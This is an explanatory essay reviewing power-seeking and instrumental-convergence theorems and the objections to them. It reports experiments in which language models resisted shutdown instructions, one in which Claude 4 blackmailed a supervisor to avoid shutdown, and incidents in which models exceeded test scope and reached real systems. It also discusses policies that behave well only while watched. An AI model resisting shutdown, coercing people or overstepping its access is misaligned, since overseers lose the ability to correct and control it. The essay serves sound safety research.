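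Turner and colleagues explain the difference by saying that POWER depends on a state's *mean* optimal value, whereas the probability that an action is optimal is more like a comparison of *medians*. A large advantage under a few reward functions raises the mean without making the action optimal under many of them.

The counterexample shows that the theorems aren't tautologies and that the claim in the paper's title holds only under certain conditions. An agent that already knows its goal has no use for flexibility in itself. The two notions agree at a proper fork, where each action leads to a separate set of endings and one set contains a copy of the other. The authors think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The road map has no proper fork, because the road north also leads to the valleys.

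### Why should a reshuffled goal matter?

In Thorstad's example, an agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to both L1 and L2, 1 to both R1 and R2, and 0 to the start and the two entrances. The agent therefore shuts down. If it maximises average reward, about 72% of the reshuffled versions of its goal would make it strictly prefer one of the rooms, but it has none of those goals. Thorstad calls facts about reshuffled goals "motivationally inert".

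In his earlier paper, he considered two reasons the reshuffled rewards might matter. They might describe the agent's own uncertainty about its rewards, but an agent that maximises expected reward has already taken that uncertainty into account. Or they might describe what its designers could easily have built instead. The second reading is more natural, but he doubts that it is true. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The swapped values are in the same orbit, but it isn't luck that he doesn't have them. Adding blackmail and murder to his available actions increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

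The authors had conceded part of this, noting that some versions of a goal may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They claim that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking when the conditions hold. On that view, the count is a starting point that evidence about how people design and train the agent can overturn.

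If a thousand endings are equally likely to be best and one of them is shutdown, a designer who wants an agent that shuts down needs about ten bits of information to single out that ending. That is very little, since a training run can include millions of examples. But if the examples never include a situation in which the agent could resist being turned off, they may provide hardly any information about what it would do there. Thorstad behaves well towards old ladies because his upbringing dealt with such cases directly, and how far training resembles that upbringing is an open question.

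A better reply is to count only plausible goals instead of every possible reshuffling. The proof needs only a swap that turns each plausible goal favouring shutdown into a plausible goal favouring survival. At least as many plausible goals then favour survival as favour shutdown. This answers the objection that most reshufflings of a real goal are absurd, such as a version of Pac-Man's score that rewards one arbitrary arrangement of ghosts and nothing else. It also makes the theorem much harder to apply, because someone has to describe the plausible goals and check the swap.

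In some realistic cases the check is almost unnecessary. In a game where the reward is a weighted sum of the iron and coal the agent has stored at the end, a capable agent has reason to stay alive and gather more if either weight is positive, and to throw everything away and gather nothing if both are negative. Designers choose positive weights because they want the agent to collect things. Counting adds little here, because the agent's self-protection already follows from what the designers asked for, by much the same reasoning as Omohundro's about the chess robot.

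### Dreamland

In his other main objection, Thorstad accepts the theorem and replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed network, which he calls Dreamland. Every state in it leads to every other in one step, and the agent can never leave. For the theorem to apply, the agent must also be able to stay in each state. Nothing the agent does there, such as counting sheep, affects anyone. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room, so entering it is optimal for most goals at every discount rate. With a thousand dream states and uniform random rewards, an agent that maximises average reward enters more than 99% of the time.

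A defender of the theorem can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers can make dangerous agents harmless by giving them a big enough dream to enter. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all alike and treat them like a single shutdown state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown unattractive. If the number of dream states is no reason to enter Dreamland, it is unclear why the number of states outside shutdown is a reason to avoid shutdown.

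The first option fails as a safety measure because engineers have no reason to build the kind of agent that Dreamland attracts. Such an agent has rewards that are independent from state to state, so one of a thousand dream states is likely to have a very high reward. An agent that wants a factory to produce more steel values all the dream states equally, so it has no reason to enter.

The steel agent also suggests an answer to Thorstad's question, based on how many differences the agent's goal is sensitive to. A goal about steel is sensitive to a great many differences in a world where the agent is running the factory, but to few or none that the agent can influence from Dreamland or from shutdown, so the agent has reason to avoid both. This reply is plausible, and probably right for many goals that people would want a machine to pursue. But the objection succeeds in showing that the reply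 depends on a premise about what those goals are like, which the theorem was supposed to do without.

### What counts as a state

The same difficulty arises without a Dreamland, because the modeller decides how finely to describe the world. Suppose the description distinguishes ten ways of being switched off, and the agent can choose among them. With uniform random rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, the share of goals for which switching off is optimal rises from 24% to about 76%, even though the rooms are the same.

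The Pac-Man example similarly depends on giving each final arrangement of the board its own game-over state. The thousands of endings that make it worth surviving the next move therefore include later deaths, and an agent that avoids dying now may be doing so to reach a later death that it prefers.

A defender can answer that the description isn't arbitrary once the agent exists. Its reward function takes particular inputs, such as a camera image or a score, and can't assign different rewards to states that produce the same input. If a switched-off machine records nothing, all the ways it could be off count as one state for its reward function. The inputs and available actions then determine mathematically which actions tend to be optimal. This is a good answer for an existing system, but it helps less with a future one, because whoever applies the theorem must first guess how that system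 will represent the world.

The results also depend on giving each state a reward and adding the rewards up, which is why only the ending matters to an agent that maximises average reward. A goal could instead assign a value to each complete history, and the choice between the two kinds of goal can make instrumental convergence much stronger or remove it.

For example, imagine a machine that first presses "on" or "off", then presses A or B nine times. If it chose "on", a screen shows the letter just pressed; otherwise the later presses do nothing and the screen stays blank. Assume the machine's goal assigns a different value to each outcome it distinguishes.

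| What the goal assigns values to | Outcomes after "on" | Outcomes after "off" | Share of reshuffled goals that favour "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The whole sequence of screens | 512 | 1 | 99.8% |
| The whole sequence of button presses | 512 | 512 | 50% |

The machine is the same in every row. If its goal depends on what appears on the screen over time, nearly all reshufflings favour staying on. If its goal depends on which buttons it presses, staying on has no advantage, because the machine can press any sequence either way. Goals about button presses are so flexible that every behaviour, including random twitching, is optimal for at least one of them.

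The last row is artificial, since a machine that is off can't press anything. If the presses stop at shutdown, only one sequence follows "off", and staying on regains its advantage. But the row describes some real modelling choices fairly well. For example, one could model a chatbot as a process that adds one message after another to a transcript, where each state is the entire text so far and nothing can interrupt the process. Every message then leads to the same number of possible continuations. With independent random rewards from a single distribution, all states have equal POWER, and no message is more likely to be optimal than any other. If the model also includes the server that runs the chatbot and a person who can switch it off, some messages may affect whether any more can follow. This breaks the symmetry, and the theorems may apply.

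## From optimal agents to trained ones

Engineers train a system by reinforcement learning by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An optimal policy is the best one possible in its environment, whether or not training would ever find it. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his co-authors used optimal policies to stand in for "highly intelligent agents" and left extending their results to "learned, real-world policies" for later work.

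Trained systems fall short of the optimum, often by a long way. A bigger difficulty is that they may not be pursuing the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot scores a point for every piece of litter it drops in a bin. The points change its network during training, but they need not give it the goal of earning points, or even of keeping floors clean. The robot might instead aim to fill bins, or it might have no goal at all, only habits that happen to work in the rooms where it was trained. We then can't infer much about what the robot will do in a new building from a proof that some action is optimal for the training reward.

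### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. Their first example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings: the player dies to a nearby ghost, or escapes and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Give the three endings the values 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to do it:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
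|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two rows and survival in four. Each row where death is best can be turned into two different rows where survival is best, one by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's.

The count works as long as changing the agent's values changes where it ends up, even if the agent chooses badly. Suppose it reaches the best ending 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. It probably dies in the first two rows and probably survives in the other four. Even an agent that always picks the worst ending dies in only two of the six rows.

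Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability. Let $\theta$ be whatever sets the agent's direction, such as a utility function or the reward used in training, and let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the agent ends up in a set of outcomes $X$. A decision procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed rearrangement of $\theta$ turns every setting that makes $A$ likelier than $B$ into one that makes $B$ likelier than $A$. It is *n-fold* retargetable if $n$ rearrangements do this, all of them produce settings that are allowed, and no two of them ever produce the same setting. Their theorem is that, in every orbit (a setting together with all its allowed rearrangements),

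$$\#\{\theta : p(B \mid \theta) > p(A \mid \theta)\} \;\geq\; n \cdot \#\{\theta : p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta)\}$$

The proof uses the Pac-Man argument again. Every setting that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two of these settings share a partner. In the table, $n$ is 2, and the inequality is 4 ≥ 2 × 2.

The retargetability condition excludes an agent that walks into the ghost for every value of $\theta$, but it is still broad. An agent that ignores $\theta$ and picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three under every setting, so it satisfies the definition trivially. By the standard of the paper's title, this agent "tends to seek power", even though it isn't seeking anything.

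As with the earlier theorems, the result depends on what $\theta$ attaches values to. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a game in which the agent has five first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If $\theta$ gives a value to each move, the agent is four-fold retargetable away from the ladder, so it dies under most settings of $\theta$. It climbs down under most settings if $\theta$ instead gives values to later states of the game. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying and less useful to anyone building an agent, which is probably right.

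### An agent that can't leave the room

The game with the ladder is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari title in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Its sparse rewards made it notoriously difficult for learning algorithms. Turner and Tadepalli ask when an agent will tend to leave the first room.

An ideal planner would nearly always leave the first room. Suppose it cares only about the screen it sees after 1,000 steps and assigns a separate value to each possible screen. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because there are more places to be and more combinations of items to hold. The number $n$ is the ratio of possible screens outside the room to those inside, rounded down, and it is large.

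Whether changing the reward can redirect a learning algorithm depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, which dates from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so it never finds a sword, and no setting of the reward redirects it. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword, can be redirected. Suppose it receives a fixed positive reward for each item it has at the end. If a key earns more than a sword, it may stay in the first room and take the key there. If the two values are swapped, it goes for the sword. The paper's list of possible endings also includes holding both items, and an agent that could reliably do that would leave the first room under any positive values. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is more retargetable still, according to the paper.

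They then explicitly speculate that this holds generally. People value training methods that can teach many different tasks, so better methods should be more retargetable. An engineer could then train an agent, perhaps unintentionally, toward an outcome that requires it to stay switched on against its designers' wishes. On this account, the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions this would take, whatever their rewards.

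The link between quality and retargetability is convincing. Its implications for safety are less clear, because designers can also steer a training method that responds to changes in the reward. The count of settings implies a risk only if designers can't tell the safe settings from the others, or if the goal a system learns can differ from the reward they chose.

### Goals that fit the training

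Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine the second possibility. They treat the training reward as fixed and ask which goal the agent has learned from it. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

More than one goal usually fits an agent's behavior in training. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did in training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

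Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down permanently or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there came up in training, so the training data don't constrain the rewards its learned goal assigns to them.

Suppose that shutting down is optimal for one compatible goal. The shutdown state pays its reward, $r_{\text{off}}$, once. Somewhere else there is a state that pays $r_{\text{on}}$ and that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits it can make there. Since shutting down is optimal,

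$$r_{\text{off}} \;\geq\; r_{\text{on}} \cdot V$$

If the agent is patient enough, $V$ is greater than 1, so $r_{\text{off}}$ is the larger of the two rewards. If we swap them, staying on yields at least $r_{\text{off}} \cdot V$ and shutting down yields $r_{\text{on}}$, so the agent stays on. The swap doesn't change anything about the training states, so the new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one.

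For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can move straight to the other state and remain there, so $V$ is 10. With rewards of 50 for shutdown and 3 for the other state, shutting down yields 50 and staying on yields 30. After the swap, shutting down yields 3 and staying on yields 500.

Each state that the agent can keep revisiting often enough gives another swap, and each swap gives a different goal. With $n$ such states, the theorem on n-fold retargetability implies that at least $n$ out of every $n+1$ compatible goals that aren't indifferent lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states are enough for 90%.

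Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, drawn at random from the goals compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the agent is patient. The agent cannot return from the new situation to any state that came up in training.

Two of these assumptions matter more than they may seem to. In the network of the previous section, an agent that shut down went on collecting the shutdown reward forever, whereas here it collects it once. Because no reward is negative, an agent can lose only that single reward by staying on. If every state were worth −1, the agent would receive a total of −1 for shutting down and −10 for staying on, and no swap would change that. The assumption that there is no way back is also strong. An office assistant that ignored an unfamiliar instruction to stop could usually go straight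 back to familiar office work.

### Does training choose the way the count does?

Turner and Tadepalli count settings of the reward, and Krakovna and Kramar count goals that fit the training. Either count predicts how a trained agent will behave only if training produces the different goals about equally often, or at least isn't biased towards the minority. Suppose ten goals fit an agent's training, and one of them favours shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the agent avoids shutdown nine times in ten. If training is a hundred times as likely to produce the shutdown goal as any one of the others, the agent shuts down about 92% of the time, even though the theorem still holds.

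Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues against the assumption that an agent chooses evenly among its options. Adding bad options barely changes what a decent person will do, as in his example of the old lady he wouldn't rob. He adds that networks, like people, learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop will probably honour one in a new setting.

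This is a good objection to the even choice, though it doesn't show that the bias favours safety. The CoinRun agent also generalised, but in the wrong way, and it seems unlikely that it ran to the end of the level by chance. Running to the end is presumably easier to learn than recognising the coin, and a bias towards what is easier to learn has nothing to do with what the designers wanted.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that the bias runs the other way. A policy with goals its designers didn't intend may behave well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else. Its high scores then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, counting compatible goals could understate the danger. But the argument starts from a policy that already has such goals and understands its own training, and it includes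 no estimate of how often training produces one.

Turner has become wary of how people use these theorems. He and Tadepalli had already warned in a footnote to their paper that reward modifies a network without ensuring that the network will "robustly optimize" reward in new situations. In later posts, he wrote that his first paper makes the serious mistake of treating reward as the thing an agent is trying to get, and that the second paper does so to a lesser degree. He considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and was reluctant to publicise the second paper because he thought it would encourage worries about utility maximisation that he finds subtly misguided. He still likes the mathematics and thinks that retargetability, unlike optimality, has some chance of applying to realistic training, but he has said that he wishes he had stopped working on power-seeking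 sooner.

### Shutdown instructions

A direct test of the counting theorems would be to train the same system many times with different rewards and count how many of the resulting systems resist shutdown. The best-known experiments on language models instead observe one or a few finished models. Each model is only one of those that training could have produced, so its behaviour can neither confirm nor refute a claim about most goals. That behaviour can still be evidence about whether trained systems reason from ends to means as the theorems assume.

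The most thorough shutdown experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Thorstad reviews. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

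In that version, the researchers had not asked the models to allow the shutdown. When they added such an instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the instruction said it applied even if shutdown cut the task short, and to 2% only when it said that allowing shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

This behavior fits Omohundro's chess robot, since a model that is off solves no more problems. But a trained habit of finishing assignments would be enough to produce it, because the models had an explicit assignment that was interrupted without explanation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to separate these explanations in 2025. When they clarified the strengthened instruction by telling three leading models that complying meant continuing to run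 the command, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

That last result is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, because an agent that wants to keep running to pursue future goals has more reason to resist permanent deletion than a brief interruption. The test is imperfect, since giving a reason also makes a request clearer and more authoritative. Ambiguity still seems to explain most of the resistance better than self-preservation does, though Grok 4's 67% is the result it explains least well.

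Even an agent with goals could behave this way. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want can prefer to keep working, but also prefer to stop once someone asks. Omohundro's chess robot has no preference for stopping when asked because he gave it a single goal.

The setting also differs from Krakovna and Kramar's. They assume that an agent that avoids shutdown enters unfamiliar situations, where its training does not constrain its goal. Here, a model that avoided shutdown went on to solve more maths problems, the sort of task its training had rewarded.

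Another 2025 experiment, by Lynch and colleagues, comes closer to the means-end reasoning in the theory. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat was clearly a means of staying on, but it is less clear whether staying on was itself a means to anything else. Stories that combine a deadline with a guilty secret are familiar, so a model that learned from human writing could have produced the blackmail by continuing that kind of story.

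### Instrumental behaviour during training

If reinforcement learning teaches models to reason from ends to means, more of it might produce more instrumental behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, where a program can check the result.

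Sixteen versions of the model responded to the same 76 prompts, which cover themes such as evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

| Stage of training | Positive responses out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
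| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final model scored lower than the first. From the first model to the last, thirteen prompts went from positive to negative and three went the other way, which would be unlikely by chance. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

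Some of the prompts describe the behaviour in openly harmful terms, so a changing reaction to the wording could explain the pattern. Alparslan and colleagues labelled the prompts for wording, and the labels accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. When they statistically removed the pattern linked to harmful wording, the difference between the first and last versions did not change.

The scoring is a bigger problem. At step 200, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses, when two judges with unrelated verdicts could reach 54%. Agreement rose to 88% for the final model, but GPT-4o flagged only nine of those responses, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with it exactly as often. The height of the peak therefore depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgments. The experimenters also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, well under a thousand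 words. If later versions reason for longer before reaching a conclusion, the judge saw less of their conclusions, which could explain part of the fall.

The results are evidence against the simple forecast that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental behaviour. They provide less evidence about retargetability, because rewards for correct sums don't depend on whether the model stays switched on, so there was no obvious reason for the model to learn to resist shutdown from this training. A positive score also doesn't establish that the model has a goal. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, it shows only that a certain kind of reasoning appeared in the text, and the model had no shutdown to evade.

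### Incidents and risk assessments

More capable models have taken actions with real effects. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general release models.

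Going outside the permitted area to get the data is instrumental behaviour in the ordinary sense of the word. One would also expect it from a system that persists too long with a task or misjudges where the exercise ends. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four other cases in which its models gained access to real systems belonging to other people. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that believes those instructions has no reason to think it is gaining power over anyone. That explanation doesn't directly apply to the British test, where the connection was deliberate.

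A search through about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as those four. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so the result isn't an estimate of how often a model would do so when given the opportunity.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on broader evidence, including experience with earlier models and experiments with deliberately adversarial training. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. In February the company had called this risk very low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted.

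Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

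Turner and Tadepalli had given the same reason why the agents of 2022 were harmless. If it still holds, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against their theory, which predicts power-seeking only from systems able to carry it out. This also makes the theory hard to refute in time to be useful. Anthropic lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The second possibility matters for every experiment in which a model behaves well, because a policy that behaves well only while it expects a penalty would also pass.

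## Agents with random goals facing a decision tree

In the theorems of Turner, Krakovna and their co-authors, an agent collects a reward in each state it visits, which is the standard set-up in reinforcement learning. Two philosophers have asked how much of instrumental convergence remains without this set-up. In both of their models, the agent faces a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and ends in outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and can assign any values to the outcomes. Since nobody knows which values it assigns, both philosophers treat the values as random and ask which branch the agent will probably take.

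Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some grains of truth but is "mostly false", while Tarsney wants to vindicate it in part. Much of their disagreement comes from what they count as an outcome and how they draw the random values.

### Random desires and a single decision

Like Thorstad, Gallow asks what an agent will pursue rather than what would help it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own intelligence first. Some people have told him that the costs of such improvements would be low for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who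 says the costs will be low is already making a claim about the agent's desires.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things might turn out, including which choices the agent makes. The agent's desires assign a number $D(W)$ to each world $W$. Gallow draws these numbers at random under three conditions. Every world has the same average value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the values of different worlds are independent.

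Now take any two acts, $A$ and $B$, and let $P_A(W)$ and $P_B(W)$ be the probabilities with which they lead to each world. The difference in expected utility is

$$\sum_W \left[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\right] D(W)$$

The bracketed weights sum to zero, so the common average cancels, and the remainder is as likely to be positive as negative. A random agent is therefore equally likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ or $B$ to $A$, however elaborate the acts are.

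With three or more acts, one of them can still be the favourite. Suppose all the values come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected utility of $A$ then has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

This is largest when $A$ leads to one world for certain and shrinks as $A$ spreads its probability over more worlds, because good and bad values average out. If one act has a certain result and two others each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, the certain act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. (The certain act is also the most likely to be worst.) This is Gallow's first bias, towards acts that leave less to chance.

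Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. Improving one's own intelligence may well leave more to chance, since an agent can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself will choose. The bias is also slight. He compares it to people's fondness for round numbers. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

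### Keeping options and keeping desires

The other two biases appear when the agent makes several choices in a row. In one of Gallow's games, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent's values for them are drawn independently at random from one distribution, today's prize has a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent waits 90% of the time. The result is the same whether the agent settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it or works backwards from what it expects to choose later.

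The argument about desires is similar. An agent will later choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first change its desires in a way that would make it choose $a$. It can therefore keep its desires and get $a$, keep them and get $b$, or change them and get $a$. If the values it assigns to these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Two of the three require it to keep its desires, so it keeps them with probability $2/3$.

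Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. His example for survival is a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans start with pulling the trigger. If it can play at most twice and the values it assigns to the endings are independent and normally distributed, the probability that it pulls the trigger in the first round is about 64%. A preference for having more choices later can thus lead an agent to risk its life.

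This is a counterexample to a universal bias towards survival, but it depends on an unusual situation in which danger is the only route to further choices. In an ordinary shutdown case, where the agent can either switch off now or choose among nine other endings, the arithmetic of the prizes applies and the agent stays on 90% of the time. Gallow's bias towards keeping desires has exceptions too. He imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press only the right one, and pressing the right one changes its desire back. This agent best serves its present goal by letting its desires change. Both biases therefore hold in simple trees and fail in some others, so the evidence for the one he accepts is more like the evidence for the one he rejects than his summary suggests.

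Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that the argument for survival doesn't need random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early makes it less likely to succeed, whatever distribution the goal came from. This is correct for such goals, and is the same argument as Omohundro's chess robot example. But Clark concedes that it shows only that the agent has an incentive to survive, not how strong that incentive is, so other things the agent values may outweigh it.

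Gallow doubts both steps of the argument that an agent with random goals would get rid of people because they are unpredictable and might cut off its later choices. A plan to eliminate humanity could leave a great deal to chance, because it depends on how humanity responds. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, since agents tend to force decisions on one another.

### Should similar outcomes have similar values?

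Readers of an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* raised two closely related objections. The first is that comparing two whole plans doesn't answer the question about instrumental convergence. Suppose one plan consists of a million small edits to the world, and another starts by improving the agent's technology and continues with 999,999 larger edits. An agent with random goals may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but for most goals, the best of all possible plans could still start with improving technology.

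Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases here. Plans that start by gaining power are more numerous if they lead to more choices, but they are less predictable, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that one could remove both biases by making everything predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same either way, and expected most goals to favour the improvement even then.

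The other objection was that Gallow shouldn't treat the values of different worlds as independent, because an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. The first objection succeeds only if this one does, as a small example shows. An agent controls a dial that starts at 0 and runs from −100 to 100. It first decides whether to improve its tools. It then makes ten moves, and on each move it can turn the dial left, turn it right or leave it alone. Each turn moves the dial by 1, or by 10 if the agent has improved its tools.

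| What the agent's goal depends on | Favour better tools | Favour the old tools | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of actions, each with an independent random value | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| How close the dial ends up to a randomly chosen whole number | 85% | 9% | 6% |

There are as many sequences with the better tools as without them, so goals of the first kind favour neither. Goals of the second kind mostly favour the better tools because most targets are too far away to reach in steps of 1. Instrumental convergence appears once the agent values neighbouring positions similarly. That is a reasonable assumption about most goals people would give a machine, but Gallow set out to see what follows without any assumption about the goals. Thorstad reads the paper as evidence that nobody can derive troubling power-seeking from almost no assumptions about what the agent wants.

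### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how the random values are distributed. His "random agent" is an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities, between 0 and 1, come from a distribution with three properties. The distribution is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping values between outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is. It is *regular*, meaning that every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability. It also gives zero probability to all outcomes having the same value, because a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent. The values needn't be independent or balanced around an average. When two branches are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

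He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a ranking puts branch X above branch Y.

- The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose X as Y.
- It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose X.
- It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses X with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

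Tarsney defines power at each branch by the set of lotteries the agent can get by following different plans from there. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. A larger set means more power, and Tarsney considers four meanings of "larger".

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery Y offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery Y offers, and every small variation on each | Absolute |
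| Permuted inclusion | X passes the inclusion test after a relabelling of Y's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | X passes the interiority test after a relabelling of Y's outcomes | Strict |

For **inclusion**, X is at least as good for the agent as Y because it includes Y's best lottery. X also offers some lottery that Y doesn't. By a standard theorem of geometry, some utility function ranks this extra lottery above everything in Y, and slightly different utility functions do the same. Regularity gives these functions a positive probability, so the agent is more likely to choose X than Y. For example, if Y gives the agent $o_1$ and X lets it pick $o_1$ or $o_2$, then an agent that prefers $o_2$ chooses X, and one that prefers $o_1$ chooses X or Y with equal probability. If no two outcomes have the same value, the agent chooses X 75% of the time.

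Under **interiority**, every agent that prefers some outcome to another chooses X without needing a coin flip. Suppose Y gives three outcomes equal chances, and X lets the agent start from those chances and move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. The agent can do better under X by shifting probability toward an outcome it prefers, so it will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach X. Under mere inclusion, it might not accept any such risk.

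These two relations cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, whatever the world does without it. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival leaves it at least as many lotteries and usually more. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so information can't shrink the set of available lotteries either. The case for money or energy is weaker, for the reasons given in the section on resources.

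Tarsney and Gallow differ on the argument about survival. If an agent's goal depends only on the number of paperclips, being off and being idle are equivalent when that number is the same, and Tarsney is right that survival takes no options away. But if the goal also covers how the agent stopped, for instance whether it complied with a request to shut down, no idle future is equivalent to complying, so inclusion no longer ranks survival above shutdown. In the roulette game, where every ending is distinct, none of the four relations ranks the two first moves. The safe option guarantees one ending and offers no others, while pulling the trigger offers several lotteries but guarantees no particular ending.

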